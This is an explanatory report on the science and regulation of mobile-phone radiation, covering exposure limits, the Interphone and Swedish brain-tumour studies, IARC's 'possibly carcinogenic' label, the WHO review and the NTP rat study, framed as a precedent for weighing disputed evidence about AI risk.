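# Mobile-phone radiation and phone use at the wheel as precedents for disputed evidence about AI risk

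## How phone radiation is measured, limited and studied

Mobile phones have led to two long arguments about safety. The first is about the radio waves they transmit while people hold them against their heads. For thirty years people have worried that this exposure might cause brain tumours or other illness, but most of the research has not confirmed it. The second is about phones distracting drivers. Good evidence of that harm came early, but laws addressed only part of it. In both cases regulators had to decide whether to act while scientists were still arguing, and people now cite both as precedents in arguments about artificial intelligence.

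The radiation dispute is the more technical of the two. It depends on a little physics and on what different kinds of study can show.

### Radio waves and heat

Radio waves, also called radiofrequency (RF) radiation, are electric and magnetic fields travelling together through space. They belong to the same family as visible light and X-rays but have a lower frequency, the number of waves that pass a point each second. An FM station transmits at about 100 million waves a second, or 100 megahertz (MHz). Phones work between 450 and 2,700 MHz, at peak powers of 0.1 to 2 watts, according to *Campi elettromagnetici e salute pubblica*, a fact sheet from Bologna's health authority, AUSL Bologna. A microwave oven runs at 2,450 MHz, inside the same band, but with several hundred times the power.

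Electromagnetic energy arrives in packets called photons, and the energy of each photon is proportional to the radiation's frequency. *Questions and Answers about Biological Effects and Potential Hazards of Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields* (Cleveland and Ulcek, 1999), a guide from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), puts the minimum energy for stripping an electron from an atom at about 10 electron-volts. X-ray photons far exceed that, but a photon at 1,000 MHz carries about four millionths of an electron-volt, less than a two-millionth of the minimum. A stronger transmitter sends more photons without raising the energy of each one. Phone radiation is therefore called "non-ionizing", and its inability to strip electrons from atoms is the main reason for doubting that phones could cause cancer as X-rays do, by breaking DNA directly.

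RF radiation can damage the body by heating it. The electric field makes water molecules rotate and moves charged particles, and their collisions with neighbouring molecules produce heat. Cleveland and Ulcek describe experiments in which an hour or less of very strong exposure gave rabbits cataracts. The eyes and testes are especially vulnerable because they have little blood flow to carry the heat away.

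A non-thermal effect, by contrast, would be a biological change from radio waves too weak to heat tissue measurably. The main dispute is whether such effects exist and whether they do any harm. Cleveland and Ulcek called the evidence ambiguous and unproven, and noted that in many cases later experiments could not reproduce the reported effects. Belyaev, Blackman and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Scientific evidence invalidates health assumptions underlying the FCC and ICNIRP exposure limit ...*. They argue that the low energy of RF photons does not rule out DNA damage, because RF radiation could damage DNA indirectly by raising a cell's output of reactive oxygen species (by-products of normal metabolism that react readily with other molecules). They cite an analysis in which 93 of 100 low-intensity experiments found such oxidative effects.

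That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because laboratories tend to publish positive results more readily than null ones and a tally counts poor experiments the same as good ones. The World Health Organization (WHO) recently commissioned a set of reviews that graded studies for quality. *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) reports that the review on oxidative stress found no effect, though with very low confidence. The question therefore remains open. Elwood and Karipidis both worked on the WHO's review of human cancer studies, so they are not outsiders.

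Even a confirmed effect is not necessarily harmful. When a microwave signal is pulsed in certain ways and at certain intensities, people can hear it as a buzz or a click, probably because the pulses create tiny pressure waves inside the head. Cleveland and Ulcek do not count this effect as a health hazard.

### How a limit is built

Regulators limit phone radiation using a measure of dose called the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power a body absorbs from radio waves, in watts per kilogram of tissue. For comparison, an adult's metabolism generates about 1 W/kg of heat at rest and about 12 W/kg when running.

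Most Western limits are based on a figure of 4 W/kg, averaged over the whole body. Belyaev and colleagues trace it to two US Navy experiments, from 1980 and 1984. Hungry rats and monkeys pressed a lever for food pellets while researchers exposed them to RF radiation, the rats for 40 minutes at a time and the monkeys for an hour. The rats began to press more slowly at somewhere between 3.8 and 4.9 W/kg, and the monkeys between 3.2 and 8.4. In a further experiment, four hours at 4 W/kg warmed monkeys by 0.7°C. Standard-setters took the slower pressing, which went with a rise in body temperature of about 1°C, as the most sensitive sign of harm. Belyaev and colleagues object that the animals were few and the sessions short. They are surely right about the sessions, because an hour of exposure cannot show what ten years of weak exposure would do.

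The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), an independent scientific body whose limits most countries use, now reaches the same figure by another route. ICNIRP's *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020) start from a 1°C rise in core temperature, the ceiling that occupational guidelines already apply to hot workplaces. Modelling predicts that a naked adult resting in a room at 28°C would need about 6 W/kg for at least an hour to warm up that much. Because measurements are scarce, ICNIRP adopted a lower figure of 4 W/kg. It then divided by 10 for trained workers, which gives 0.4 W/kg, and by 50 for the general public, which gives 0.08 W/kg. The public's divisor is larger because the public includes frail people and people who don't know they are exposed. ICNIRP concedes that scientific uncertainty has fallen enough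 since 1998 to justify smaller divisors, but it kept the old ones so that the rules would stay stable.

For a 70-kilogram adult, the whole-body limit of 0.08 W/kg comes to 5.6 watts. A phone emits at most 2 watts, so this limit hardly constrains phone makers. They are constrained by the local limit, which applies to the small lump of tissue nearest the antenna.

The international and American limits for the head differ. ICNIRP estimates that it takes at least 20 W/kg, averaged over a 10-gram cube of tissue, to heat the deeper tissue of the head by 2°C, and it divides by 10 to get a public limit of 2 W/kg. It uses a fiftyfold margin for the whole body, but accepts a smaller one for the head because local heating depends less on the weather or on how well a person sweats, and because the injury is less serious. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiofrequency radiation exposure limits*, which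 the FCC adopted in 1996, set 1.6 W/kg over any 1 gram. That is 20 times the whole-body limit, on the reasoning that the most exposed spot absorbs 10 to 20 times the body's average. The American limit is stricter by more than the difference between 1.6 and 2, because a 1-gram cube includes less of the cooler tissue around a hot spot, which would lower the average. It is looser for the outer ear, which it classes with hands and feet and allows 4 W/kg over 10 grams, while ICNIRP counts the ear as part of the head.

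All these limits are meant to protect against heating. In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described the American limits as protecting against thermal effects "but not" non-thermal ones. ICNIRP considers reports of non-thermal harm, but as a rule accepts an effect only if other researchers have verified it, the work is of sufficient quality, and the result fits current scientific understanding. The last test is hard to meet for non-thermal effects because nobody has established a mechanism. Some Russian and eastern European limits have been stricter. Cleveland and Ulcek suggest this may be because their designers aimed to prevent any biological effect, harmful or not.

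### What each kind of study can show

Most of the evidence on cancer comes from comparing phone users with non-users. The result is usually a relative risk, which is the rate of a disease in the exposed group divided by the rate in the unexposed group. Suppose researchers follow 100,000 phone users and 100,000 non-users for ten years, and find 60 brain tumours among the users and 50 among the others. The relative risk is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2, where 1 would mean no difference.

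Ten extra tumours could easily be luck, so researchers add a confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, usually at the 95 percent level. In this example it runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the data fit a slight protective effect, no effect, or a 70 percent increase. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the interval narrows to roughly 1.07 to 1.35, and chance becomes a poor explanation. The interval accounts only for chance. If the researchers measured phone use badly, a bigger study narrows the interval without correcting that error.

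In a case-control study, researchers ask people who have a brain tumour, and similar people who do not, about their past phone use. This is quick and suits rare diseases, since nobody has to wait for tumours to appear. The typical weakness is recall bias. A patient looking for a cause may remember more calls, or more calls on the side of the tumour, than took place. A brain tumour may also interfere with memory, according to slides from the US National Cancer Institute.

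In a cohort study, researchers record exposure first and then follow people to see who falls ill, so illness cannot bias what people report about their phone use. *Get the facts*, from the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), ranks large cohort studies above case-control studies. But cohort studies are slow and expensive. In the example above, only 60 tumours occurred among 100,000 users in a decade, and if a tumour takes 20 years to develop, a study of that length would miss it. The exposure data can also be crude. Some researchers rely on phone companies' records, which usually show only who holds the subscription, so a person who spends all day on an employer's phone may count as a non-user.

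Neither design lets researchers decide who uses a phone, so users and non-users may differ in other ways that affect their health. Crash researchers avoid part of this problem by comparing the same driver at different times. Elwood and Karipidis explain that under the grading scheme the WHO's reviewers used, even a well-run observational study can earn no more than "moderate" confidence, because the top grade requires controlled exposure. No one will run a trial that assigns volunteers to twenty years of heavy phone use, so human evidence on cancer can earn at most "moderate" confidence, whether or not it suggests harm.

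Animal experiments do control the exposure, but they have other problems, which the Australian radiation agency describes in ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer in rats* (2026). Researchers use high doses to make a rare effect visible, and a high dose may cause tumours through some other injury, such as overheating, that phone users never suffer. The usual guideline recommends groups of only about 50 rats. Gliomas, a type of brain tumour, occur in 0 to 4 percent of unexposed rats, so at 2 percent a researcher expects one rat with a glioma in a group, or two if exposure doubles the risk. Longer-lived rats also have more time to develop tumours, which distorts the comparison if one group outlives the other. Rat gliomas also lack some of the molecular features of human ones. Elwood and Karipidis regard animal studies as evidence of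 potential harm and studies of people as evidence of actual harm.

### Hazard, risk and precaution

Toxicologists distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose, and risk is the chance of harm at the dose people receive. RF radiation is a hazard because a high enough dose can heat tissue until it cooks. How much risk it poses to someone making a call is a separate question, and much public alarm comes from confusing hazard with risk.

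Governments often have to decide before the science is settled. The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone proportionate protection against serious harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment included a version of it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) said the European Union would apply it when scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect but their evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. Any measure must then meet six conditions. It should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, so a total ban will not always be the right response. It should not discriminate between comparable situations, and it should be consistent with existing measures in similar fields. Officials should weigh the benefits and costs of acting and of doing nothing,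 and review the measure as the science develops. The measure should also be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission allowed that the right answer may sometimes be not to act, and that a research project or a recommendation can count as action.

The Commission also warned against confusing the principle with the caution that scientists build into their own assessments. The divisor of 50 in the RF limits is mostly this scientific caution, a safety margin for an undisputed harm. The precautionary principle is relevant to non-thermal effects, where the harm itself is in doubt. ICNIRP sees no need for it because it finds no evidence that further precautionary measures would benefit public health.

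Critics of the precautionary principle, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, say that it can paralyse decisions. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports that complaint along with the European Environment Agency's reply, based on historical cases, that harm has usually spread by the time strong proof arrives. Elwood and Karipidis note that science cannot prove the absence of any risk. Yet under the principle, authorities may, case by case, require a manufacturer to prove the absence of danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex. If that requirement is read strictly, no phone could meet it, and a precaution that lasted until one did would never end. The Commission's demand for review is therefore very important.

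A regulator raises a false alarm when it protects people against a harm that proves absent or trivial, and misses a warning when it fails to act on early evidence of a real harm. Acting on weaker evidence leads to more false alarms and fewer missed warnings, and no standard of evidence eliminates both. Phone radiation is the obvious candidate for a false alarm and phone use at the wheel for a missed warning, although how well either label fits depends on what regulators did.

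People now compare phones with AI largely because of the timing. Mobile phones went from a novelty in 1987 to almost universal use in developed countries by 2006, and they now have billions of users. According to Elwood and Karipidis, a WHO task group had still not delivered its overall assessment of the radiation in July 2026. AI has spread faster, reaching more than a billion people within about four years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and researchers still dispute many of its harms. The European Environment Agency worries that innovation moves so fast that by the time anyone has clear evidence of harm, the makers have modified the technology and can again claim it is safe. The OECD also reports this concern, which applies to both phones and AI.

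## The brain-tumour studies and the "possibly carcinogenic" label

A phone held to the ear exposes the head to far more radiation than the rest of the body, so researchers who suspected a cancer risk looked there first. In the late 1990s several expert groups called for such research, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, agreed to coordinate it. Scientists still disagree about what the resulting study, Interphone, found.

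### Interphone

*Brain tumour risk in relation to mobile telephone use* (INTERPHONE Study Group, 2010) compared the phone use of people with and without brain tumours in 13 countries. The patients, diagnosed between 2000 and 2004, included 2,708 with glioma and 2,409 with meningioma, a slow-growing and mostly benign tumour of the brain's lining. The researchers matched each patient with at least one person of the same sex and region and of similar age who had no such tumour. Everyone was between 30 and 59, the ages at which the researchers expected to find most phone users. Interviewers asked how many calls people had made, how long the calls lasted and which ear they used. Anyone who had averaged one call a week for six months counted as a "regular user", which is very light use by present standards.

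A case-control study cannot measure rates of disease, because the researchers choose how many ill and healthy people to include. It gives an odds ratio instead, which for a disease as rare as glioma is practically the same as the relative risk. Among the glioma patients, 1,666 were regular users and 1,042 were not, so the odds were 1.60. Among the people without tumours, the numbers were 1,894 and 1,078, so the odds were 1.76. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.91. When the researchers compared each patient only with his or her own matched controls and adjusted for education, the ratio fell to 0.81, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.94. For meningioma it was 0.79. Taken literally, these ratios would mean that regular use, which could be as little as one call a week, prevents about a fifth of these tumours.

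The researchers did not believe that phones protect against glioma. Their best explanation was that patients and controls had agreed to take part at different rates. About 64 percent of the glioma patients completed an interview, but only 53 percent of the controls did. Some of those who refused answered a few short questions, and a smaller share of them were regular phone users than of the people interviewed. Since more controls than patients refused, the interviewed controls probably included too many phone users, which made phone use look less common among patients by comparison. The group estimated that this lowered the figure by 5 to 15 percent, so it does not fully explain a shortfall of 19 percent. Early symptoms of a tumour may also have put some people off getting a phone, though that could affect the results only for people who had started using one within the past year or two.

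The result for the heaviest users attracted more attention. The researchers split regular users into ten groups by their total hours of calls. For glioma, the relative risk was below 1 in eight of the first nine groups, including the ninth, where it was 0.71. In the top group, people with 1,640 hours or more, it was 1.40 (1.03 to 1.89). Spread over ten years, 1,640 hours is about 27 minutes a day. The risk from a carcinogen normally rises with the dose, but here it showed no upward trend across the first nine groups.

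Faulty memory probably explains part of the jump. Ten patients, and none of the controls, claimed to have talked on a mobile phone for 12 hours a day or more. Swerdlow and colleagues' *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study* (2011) points out that interviewers in nearly every country typed answers straight into a laptop, so there was no paper record to check absurd figures against. When the Interphone group dropped everyone who claimed more than five hours a day, the relative risk fell to 1.27 and the interval widened to include 1 (0.92 to 1.75). When they kept those people but capped their reported use at five hours, the relative risk hardly changed from the original estimate. The group did not know which correction was better, if either. Where they could compare answers with phone companies' records, patients seemed to have overstated their calls from three to five years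 earlier by more than the controls had.

Two other results count against a real effect. Among the heavy users, the highest relative risk (3.77) was in people who had owned a phone for less than five years, although that figure rests on 23 patients and 8 controls. A slow-acting carcinogen ought to raise risk most in those who had used phones longest. People remember how many calls they made better than how long the calls lasted, and even the tenth who made the most calls had no excess risk (relative risk 0.96).

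Some results are harder to dismiss. Among the heaviest users, the excess was larger for tumours of the temporal lobe, the part of the brain nearest the ear (1.87, with an interval of 1.09 to 3.22), and for tumours on the side where the patient usually held the phone (1.96, against 1.25 on the other side). The temporal-lobe figure is the better evidence, because recall bias can easily affect which side patients report but is unlikely to differ between lobes.

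*Mobile phone use and risk of glioma in adults*, a British study of 966 glioma patients, shows signs of recall bias. The relative risk was 0.94 overall, but 1.24 on the side where patients said they held the phone and 0.75 on the opposite side. Phones might conceivably cause tumours next to the handset, but they could hardly prevent them on the other side of the head, so the likeliest explanation is that some patients misremembered which ear they had used. Interphone's own check was more reassuring. Interviewers in three countries handed people a phone and watched which ear they put it to. Patients contradicted their earlier answer more often than controls did, but about as often in one direction as in the other.

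Much of the dispute is about whom to compare the heavy users with. If the non-users are a distorted group, researchers can leave them out and compare heavy users with light ones. Carlberg and Hardell (2017), in *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk*, stress that the top tenth of users then has a relative risk of 1.82 (1.15 to 2.89), which rises to 2.82 (1.09 to 7.32) when the analysis also pairs patients with the controls nearest to them in age and interview date. *Case-control study of the association between malignant brain tumours*, from the same research group, uses a similar method and finds a relative risk of 2.18 for users of ten years or more, compared with people who had used a phone for one to two years. But those newest users had a relative risk of only 0.62 in the main analysis, and they are the people most likely to have limited their phone use because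 of early symptoms. Comparing other users with a group whose risk is understated makes their risk look higher.

In IARC's *Interphone study reports on mobile phone use and brain cancer risk* (2010), the agency's director, Christopher Wild, said that the data did not establish an increased risk but merited further investigation. Siegal Sadetzki, one of the researchers, told Science News that the study "did not confirm or dismiss" a link (*Interphone study finds hints of brain cancer risk in heavy cell-phone users*, 2010). Half of the mobile-phone users in the study had spent no more than about 100 hours on the phone in their lives. Hardly any had used one for more than 12 years, so Interphone could not detect a tumour that takes longer than that to appear.

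### The Swedish studies and the Danish cohort

Most of the evidence for harm comes from a series of case-control studies by the Swedish researcher Lennart Hardell and his colleagues. The first three covered patients diagnosed up to 2003 and found more malignant brain tumours among people with higher total use of mobile phones and of cordless home phones. A later study of tumours diagnosed between 2007 and 2009 again found higher risks in the temporal lobe and on the side of the head where people held the phone.

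Hardell's group counted people who used only a cordless phone as exposed, while Interphone counted them as unexposed. If cordless phones were as harmful as mobiles, Interphone's comparison group would contain many exposed people, and its relative risks would be too low. But cordless phones transmit at a tenth to a hundredth of the power of the early mobiles, so the effect would have to depend on something other than power. Other researchers have criticised the methods of the Swedish studies, and the INTERPHONE Study Group noted the criticism when it compared results. A French case-control study by Coureau and colleagues, which Carlberg and Hardell cite, also found a raised risk, with a relative risk of 2.89 (1.41 to 5.93) among people with 896 hours of calls or more.

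*Mobile phones and head tumours* argues that the studies reporting no effect had too few long-term users to find one. According to the paper, only 5 percent of the patients in an earlier Interphone update had ten years of exposure. In the final glioma data, the share was 252 of 2,708, or about 9 percent.

Danish researchers used subscription records, so they did not have to rely on people's memory of their phone use. They followed mobile phone subscribers for 8.5 years on average and found no more brain tumours than expected, even among those who had subscribed for ten years or longer. But subscription records put some phone users in the wrong group, and such errors pull the relative risk towards 1. If phones raised the risk by half, four fifths of subscribers used their phones, and a fifth of non-subscribers used someone else's, the subscribers' risk would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 times the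 baseline and the non-subscribers' would be 1.1 times. The researchers would then find a relative risk of 1.27 instead of 1.5. A large cohort could still detect that, but it might well miss a smaller effect.

### What IARC decided in 2011

In May 2011, 31 scientists from 14 countries met in Lyon for eight days to classify RF radiation. IARC's panels first grade the evidence from people and from animals, and then combine the grades into a group. These were the usual routes under the rules of the time:

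| Group | Label | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited evidence in people, sufficient in animals |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Limited evidence in people, less than sufficient in animals |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Inadequate evidence in people, inadequate or limited in animals |
| 4 | Probably not carcinogenic | Evidence suggesting no effect in people and animals |

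The IARC panel classified mobile-phone radiation as Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". IARC (2011) described the evidence as "limited" for glioma and for acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour of the nerve that connects the ear to the brain, and as inadequate for every other cancer. By IARC's definition, evidence is limited when a panel finds a causal explanation credible but cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence. The panel relied mainly on Interphone and on Hardell's studies. Interphone's researchers had written a year earlier that bias and error "prevent a causal interpretation" of their results. The two conclusions are similar in that both leave open whether mobile phones cause these tumours.

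The label describes how strong the evidence of a hazard is, not how large the risk is. Under IARC's definitions, "possibly" and "probably" have "no quantitative significance". An agent that raises a cancer rate by 1 percent belongs in Group 1 if the evidence is strong enough, while one that might double the rate can be in Group 2B because good studies are lacking. The panel did not estimate the size of any risk. Unfortunately, the sentence announcing this also mentioned a 40 percent increase among Interphone's heaviest users, the only figure for risk in the announcement's summary of results.

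IARC counted about 238,000 new brain cancers worldwide in 2008, two thirds of them gliomas, or roughly 2.4 gliomas a year for every 100,000 people. If the 40% increase in Interphone were real, 100,000 heavy users would have about one extra glioma a year. This estimate is crude, because rates differ by age and country, but it shows the scale of the risk.

People read the label according to what they already wanted. In a message published by W.E.E.P. News (2011), the campaigner Cindy Sage wrote that new safety standards were "urgently needed". But setting a safety limit requires knowing the dose at which harm begins, and the classification did not give one. The American Cancer Society's *Otis Brawley responds to IARC Classification of Cell Phones as Possible Carcinogenic* (2011) called the evidence enough for concern but not conclusive, and left individuals to decide whether to use a headset.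 Brawley, the society's chief medical officer, added that coffee was in the same group. The comparison is a fair warning against panic, but it gives no information about phones, because two agents can share a grade of evidence and have nothing else in common.

Jonathan Samet, who chaired the panel, later spoke of "the ambiguity of the 2B classification" to Microwave News, a newsletter long critical of ICNIRP. Wiedemann and Croft (2024) reviewed experiments on how people perceive the risk when they read IARC's classification of radio waves, and recommended ways to communicate it better. Under a recent update to the working procedure between IARC and the WHO, announcements should mention the context of risk assessment where appropriate.

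### The later studies and the WHO's review

Researchers later tried to fix the weaknesses of Interphone. The Million Women Study in the United Kingdom and the international COSMOS project are large cohort studies, which avoid recall bias. Elwood and Karipidis report that neither found an increased risk.

MOBI-Kids looked at young people, whom Interphone had left out. Researchers in 14 countries compared 899 young brain-tumour patients with 1,910 controls who had appendicitis, and found no increased risk associated with phone use. *Impact of Radiofrequency Exposure From Mobile Phones* describes the Japanese and Korean part of the study, which had only 118 patients. The heaviest third of users there had an odds ratio of 1.61, with a confidence interval of 0.72 to 3.60, which is compatible with anything from a lower risk to more than triple the risk. The heaviest user in that group reported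 18,760 hours of calls, or about five hours a day for ten years, so implausible answers may be a problem here too.

The WHO then commissioned a review of all the human evidence. Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, screened about 5,000 articles and included 63, with participants from 22 countries. They graded each study for bias and pooled the results. The table gives their relative risks for people who had ever used a mobile phone, or used one regularly, compared with people who had not. The number of studies behind each figure comes from BfS's *Spotlight on "The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk"* (2025), a summary from Germany's radiation protection office.

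| Tumour | Studies pooled | Relative risk (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 13 | 1.01 (0.89 to 1.13) |
| Meningioma | 10 | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.02) |
| Acoustic neuroma | 11 | 1.03 (0.85 to 1.24) |
| Pituitary tumours | 5 | 0.81 (0.61 to 1.06) |
| Salivary gland tumours | 10 | 0.91 (0.78 to 1.06) |
| Brain tumours in young people | 3 | 1.06 (0.74 to 1.51) |

The reviewers rated their certainty as moderate for all six, the highest grade observational studies normally receive. For glioma, meningioma and acoustic neuroma, they also found no rise in risk with years since first use, hours of calls or number of calls. A second part, Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2025), covered leukaemia, non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and thyroid cancer. It found relative risks between 0.99 and 1.05, but certainty was low because there were few studies.

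An average near 1 can hide large differences between studies, and the results for glioma among people with ten or more years of phone use varied widely. The reviewers tested for this by removing one study at a time. Only one removal made much difference, lowering the glioma figure to 0.96. That study was probably one of Hardell's. Alberto Nájera, a physicist who was not one of the review's authors, told Science Media Centre Spain, for *Exposure to radiofrequency fields from mobile phone use ...* (2024), that the Swedish studies pull the estimate upwards. When the reviewers kept only the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the glioma figure for users of ten years or more was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.05), and the variation between studies almost vanished.

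### The critics and the replies

Microwave News' *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2024) objected first to the review's authors. Karipidis was vice chair of ICNIRP, the body whose exposure limits the review tends to support, and another author was its scientific secretary. Several had rejected a cancer link for years, two of them as members of the Interphone team. The newsletter considered the review's result a foregone conclusion.

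The complaint has some force. A review requires many judgements about which studies to trust, and the WHO could have chosen a more mixed team. BfS rightly declined to evaluate the paper because its own staff had helped to write it. Elwood and Karipidis reply that few scientists are free of conflicts, if only because they want to support their own earlier results. The critics have conflicts too. The International Commission on the Biological Effects of Electromagnetic Fields (ICBE-EMF), which published the most detailed attack, exists to oppose ICNIRP.

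In its letter, ICBE-EMF argued that the reviewers had pooled badly designed studies, used exposure categories that did not reflect real exposure, distorted the evidence on cancer trends, understated the uncertainty about tumours that take decades to develop, and ignored guidance on how to conduct such reviews. Microwave News singled out the Danish cohort, which IARC's panel had set aside as uninformative in 2011 but the reviewers included. The reviewers published a reply, and ICBE-EMF responded to it.

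The objection to the exposure categories is valid for "ever use", which groups someone who calls once a week with someone who calls for hours a day. It is weaker against the analyses by years, hours and number of calls, which also showed no rise in risk. The Danish cohort matters less than the dispute over it suggests, because the reviewers repeated the analysis with each study removed in turn, which would have shown whether the result depended on that cohort.

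The point about slow tumours is the strongest. The review's longest category of phone use is ten years or more, and few people in the older studies had used phones for much longer than that. The review would therefore mostly miss a risk that appears only after 25 years.

Different teams have also pooled largely the same studies and reached opposite conclusions. In 2020 a Korean and American group that included Joel Moskowitz of the University of California, Berkeley, found evidence of increased tumour risk. A critical letter and a reply followed. Karipidis and colleagues count eighteen such pooled analyses since 2012 and acknowledge that they often conflict.

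Four Italian doctors made a different complaint, that the review showed only a lack of certainty and should have discussed precaution. Elwood and Karipidis partly agree with the first point. They accept that on many topics the evidence is too poor to show a risk or rule one out. The review concludes only that phones "likely" do not raise the risk. ARPANSA (2024), Karipidis's employer, went further and quoted him as more confident that radio waves from wireless technology are "not a human health hazard". That overstates the result, because studies of phone users measure risk and cannot rule out a hazard.

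### What cancer registries can rule out

Cancer registries provide a check that does not depend on anyone's memory. If phones cause brain cancer, it should become more common in countries where nearly everybody takes up phones. Let p be the share of adults who use phones and R their relative risk. If non-users fall ill at the baseline rate, the national rate is the baseline multiplied by (1 − p) + pR, or 1 + p(R − 1). With p = 0.8 and R = 1.5, the multiplier is 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, so registries should record 40 percent more cases once the tumours have had time to develop.

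The rate of glioma among New Zealanders aged 10 to 69 fell slightly from 1995 to 2020, according to Elwood and Karipidis. The data can reasonably exclude a 15 percent increase in risk for all users, even if tumours take 20 years to appear. That delay weakens the test, but about half of New Zealanders used a mobile phone by 2000, so with a relative risk of 1.5 the rate should still have been 25 percent higher in 2020. Three simulation studies that Karipidis and colleagues reviewed likewise found that relative risks above 1.5 after ten years or more were definitely implausible. A decline in some other cause of glioma could have hidden a rise, but it would have had to be about the right size and come at about the right time in several countries.

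Incidence trends are a much weaker check on a risk confined to the heaviest users. Suppose 80 percent of adults use phones and only the top tenth of them, 8 percent of adults, have Interphone's relative risk of 1.4. Overall incidence is then multiplied by 1 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 1.03, and no registry could detect a 3 percent rise. Even Carlberg and Hardell's preferred figure of 2.82 for that group gives a rise of only about 15 percent, which is at the limit of what the New Zealand data can exclude. So the trends count heavily against a broad risk to ordinary users but do little to weaken Interphone's finding for the top tenth. The check ought to become more sensitive as half an hour of calls a day becomes ordinary, except that newer phones transmit less on average, so an hour of calls no longer means the same dose.

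Critics also dispute which ages researchers count. In 2018 Karipidis and colleagues published an analysis of Australian trends that left out everyone over 59, the age group with the most brain tumours. Bruce Armstrong, an epidemiologist who had worked on Interphone and sat on IARC's panel, called this exclusion irrational. The New Zealand analysis includes people up to 69, which partly addresses the objection.

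### Where the re-evaluation stands

The 2011 classification still applies. In 2019 an advisory group told IARC to make a new evaluation a high priority for 2020 to 2024, but it never took place. According to Microwave News' *IARC Again Asked to Review RF Cancer Risk, Just Not Right Away* (2024), IARC's director, Elisabete Weiderpass, first suggested a date before the end of 2024, then decided to wait for a Korean and Japanese repeat of an American rat study. Its results appeared in January 2026.

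Another advisory group repeated the recommendation in 2024, citing new evidence from people and animals, but asked IARC to wait until the second half of the 2025–2029 period, which means late 2027 at the earliest. About a hundred agents have the same priority, and IARC can evaluate only a small proportion of them. The programme's July 2026 newsletter (IARC, 2026) listed meetings on cannabis smoking in November 2026 and on lead and cadmium in October 2027, but gave no date for RF radiation. IARC usually announces its meetings about a year ahead, so a meeting on RF radiation looks more likely in 2028 or later than in 2027.

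A new panel could decide that the human evidence has become weaker since 2011 and still leave the label unchanged. In June 2026 IARC put three plasticisers in Group 2B although it judged the human evidence on each of them inadequate. For two of them, it found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and strong evidence of a mechanism. The future classification of RF radiation may therefore depend less on Interphone than on how the panel judges the rat studies.

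## The American rat study and its repetition in Japan and Korea

In May 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the National Toxicology Program (NTP), the federal programme that tests suspected poisons on animals, to study phone radiation. Phones were spreading fast and little was known about long-term exposure. Most long-term rat experiments up to 2016 found no effect on cancer, according to Lin (2022), in *Carcinogenesis from chronic exposure to radio-frequency radiation*. But many of the researchers held the animals still during exposure, which stresses them, and stress affects how tumours grow. Few repeated anyone else's experiment. The NTP published its final reports in November 2018, 19 years after the request. The work took about ten years and cost $30 million.

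### How the NTP exposed its animals

Much of that time went into developing equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Zurich foundation, IT'IS, designed chambers whose walls reflect radio waves to make the field roughly even throughout, so the animals could move freely and still absorb a known dose. Pilot studies in Chicago established how much radiation the animals could absorb without losing control of their body temperature. In the main experiment, the researchers exposed pregnant rats to the radiation, and then their offspring, for about two years, most of a rat's life.

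The rats absorbed 1.5, 3 or 6 W/kg over the whole body, on and off for about 18 hours a day. Each group had 90 males. Some rats were exposed to GSM, a digital phone standard first developed for Europe, and others to CDMA, a rival standard common in the United States. Mice received between 2.5 and 10 W/kg. Pathologists examined 40 tissues from nearly 3,000 animals.

The National Toxicology Program's *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation* puts the top dose, 6 W/kg, at four times the maximum human exposure. This figure is based on the American limit of 1.6 W/kg for the most exposed gram of the head. The top dose was 75 times the public limit for the whole body, 0.08 W/kg. *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety* calls the comparison with the local limit problematic because the rats absorbed radiation all over their bodies. Melnick, who led the study's design, defends the doses in *Commentary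 on the utility of the National Toxicology Program study*. He argues that the intensity in the rats' brains was close to what a phone can deliver to the part of the brain beside it. This is a fair defence of the brain results, but it helps less with the heart, where the NTP found its best evidence, because very little radiation from a phone at the ear gets that far.

### What the NTP found

The NTP grades the evidence that an agent causes cancer in animals as "clear", "some", "equivocal" or "no" evidence. In male rats, it found clear evidence that the radiation caused malignant schwannomas in the heart, and some evidence that it caused malignant gliomas in the brain and tumours of the adrenal glands. Schwannomas grow from the cells that sheathe nerves, as do the acoustic neuromas that IARC had considered in people. In female rats, and in mice of both sexes, the NTP could not tell whether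 the radiation had caused any of the tumours.

NTP staff had drafted a rating of "some evidence" for the heart tumours. In March 2018 a panel of external scientists reviewed the drafts at a three-day public meeting and recommended the top grade, "clear evidence", which the NTP accepted. Like IARC's labels, the grade is not an estimate of risk, and the NTP warned against applying the results directly to phone users.

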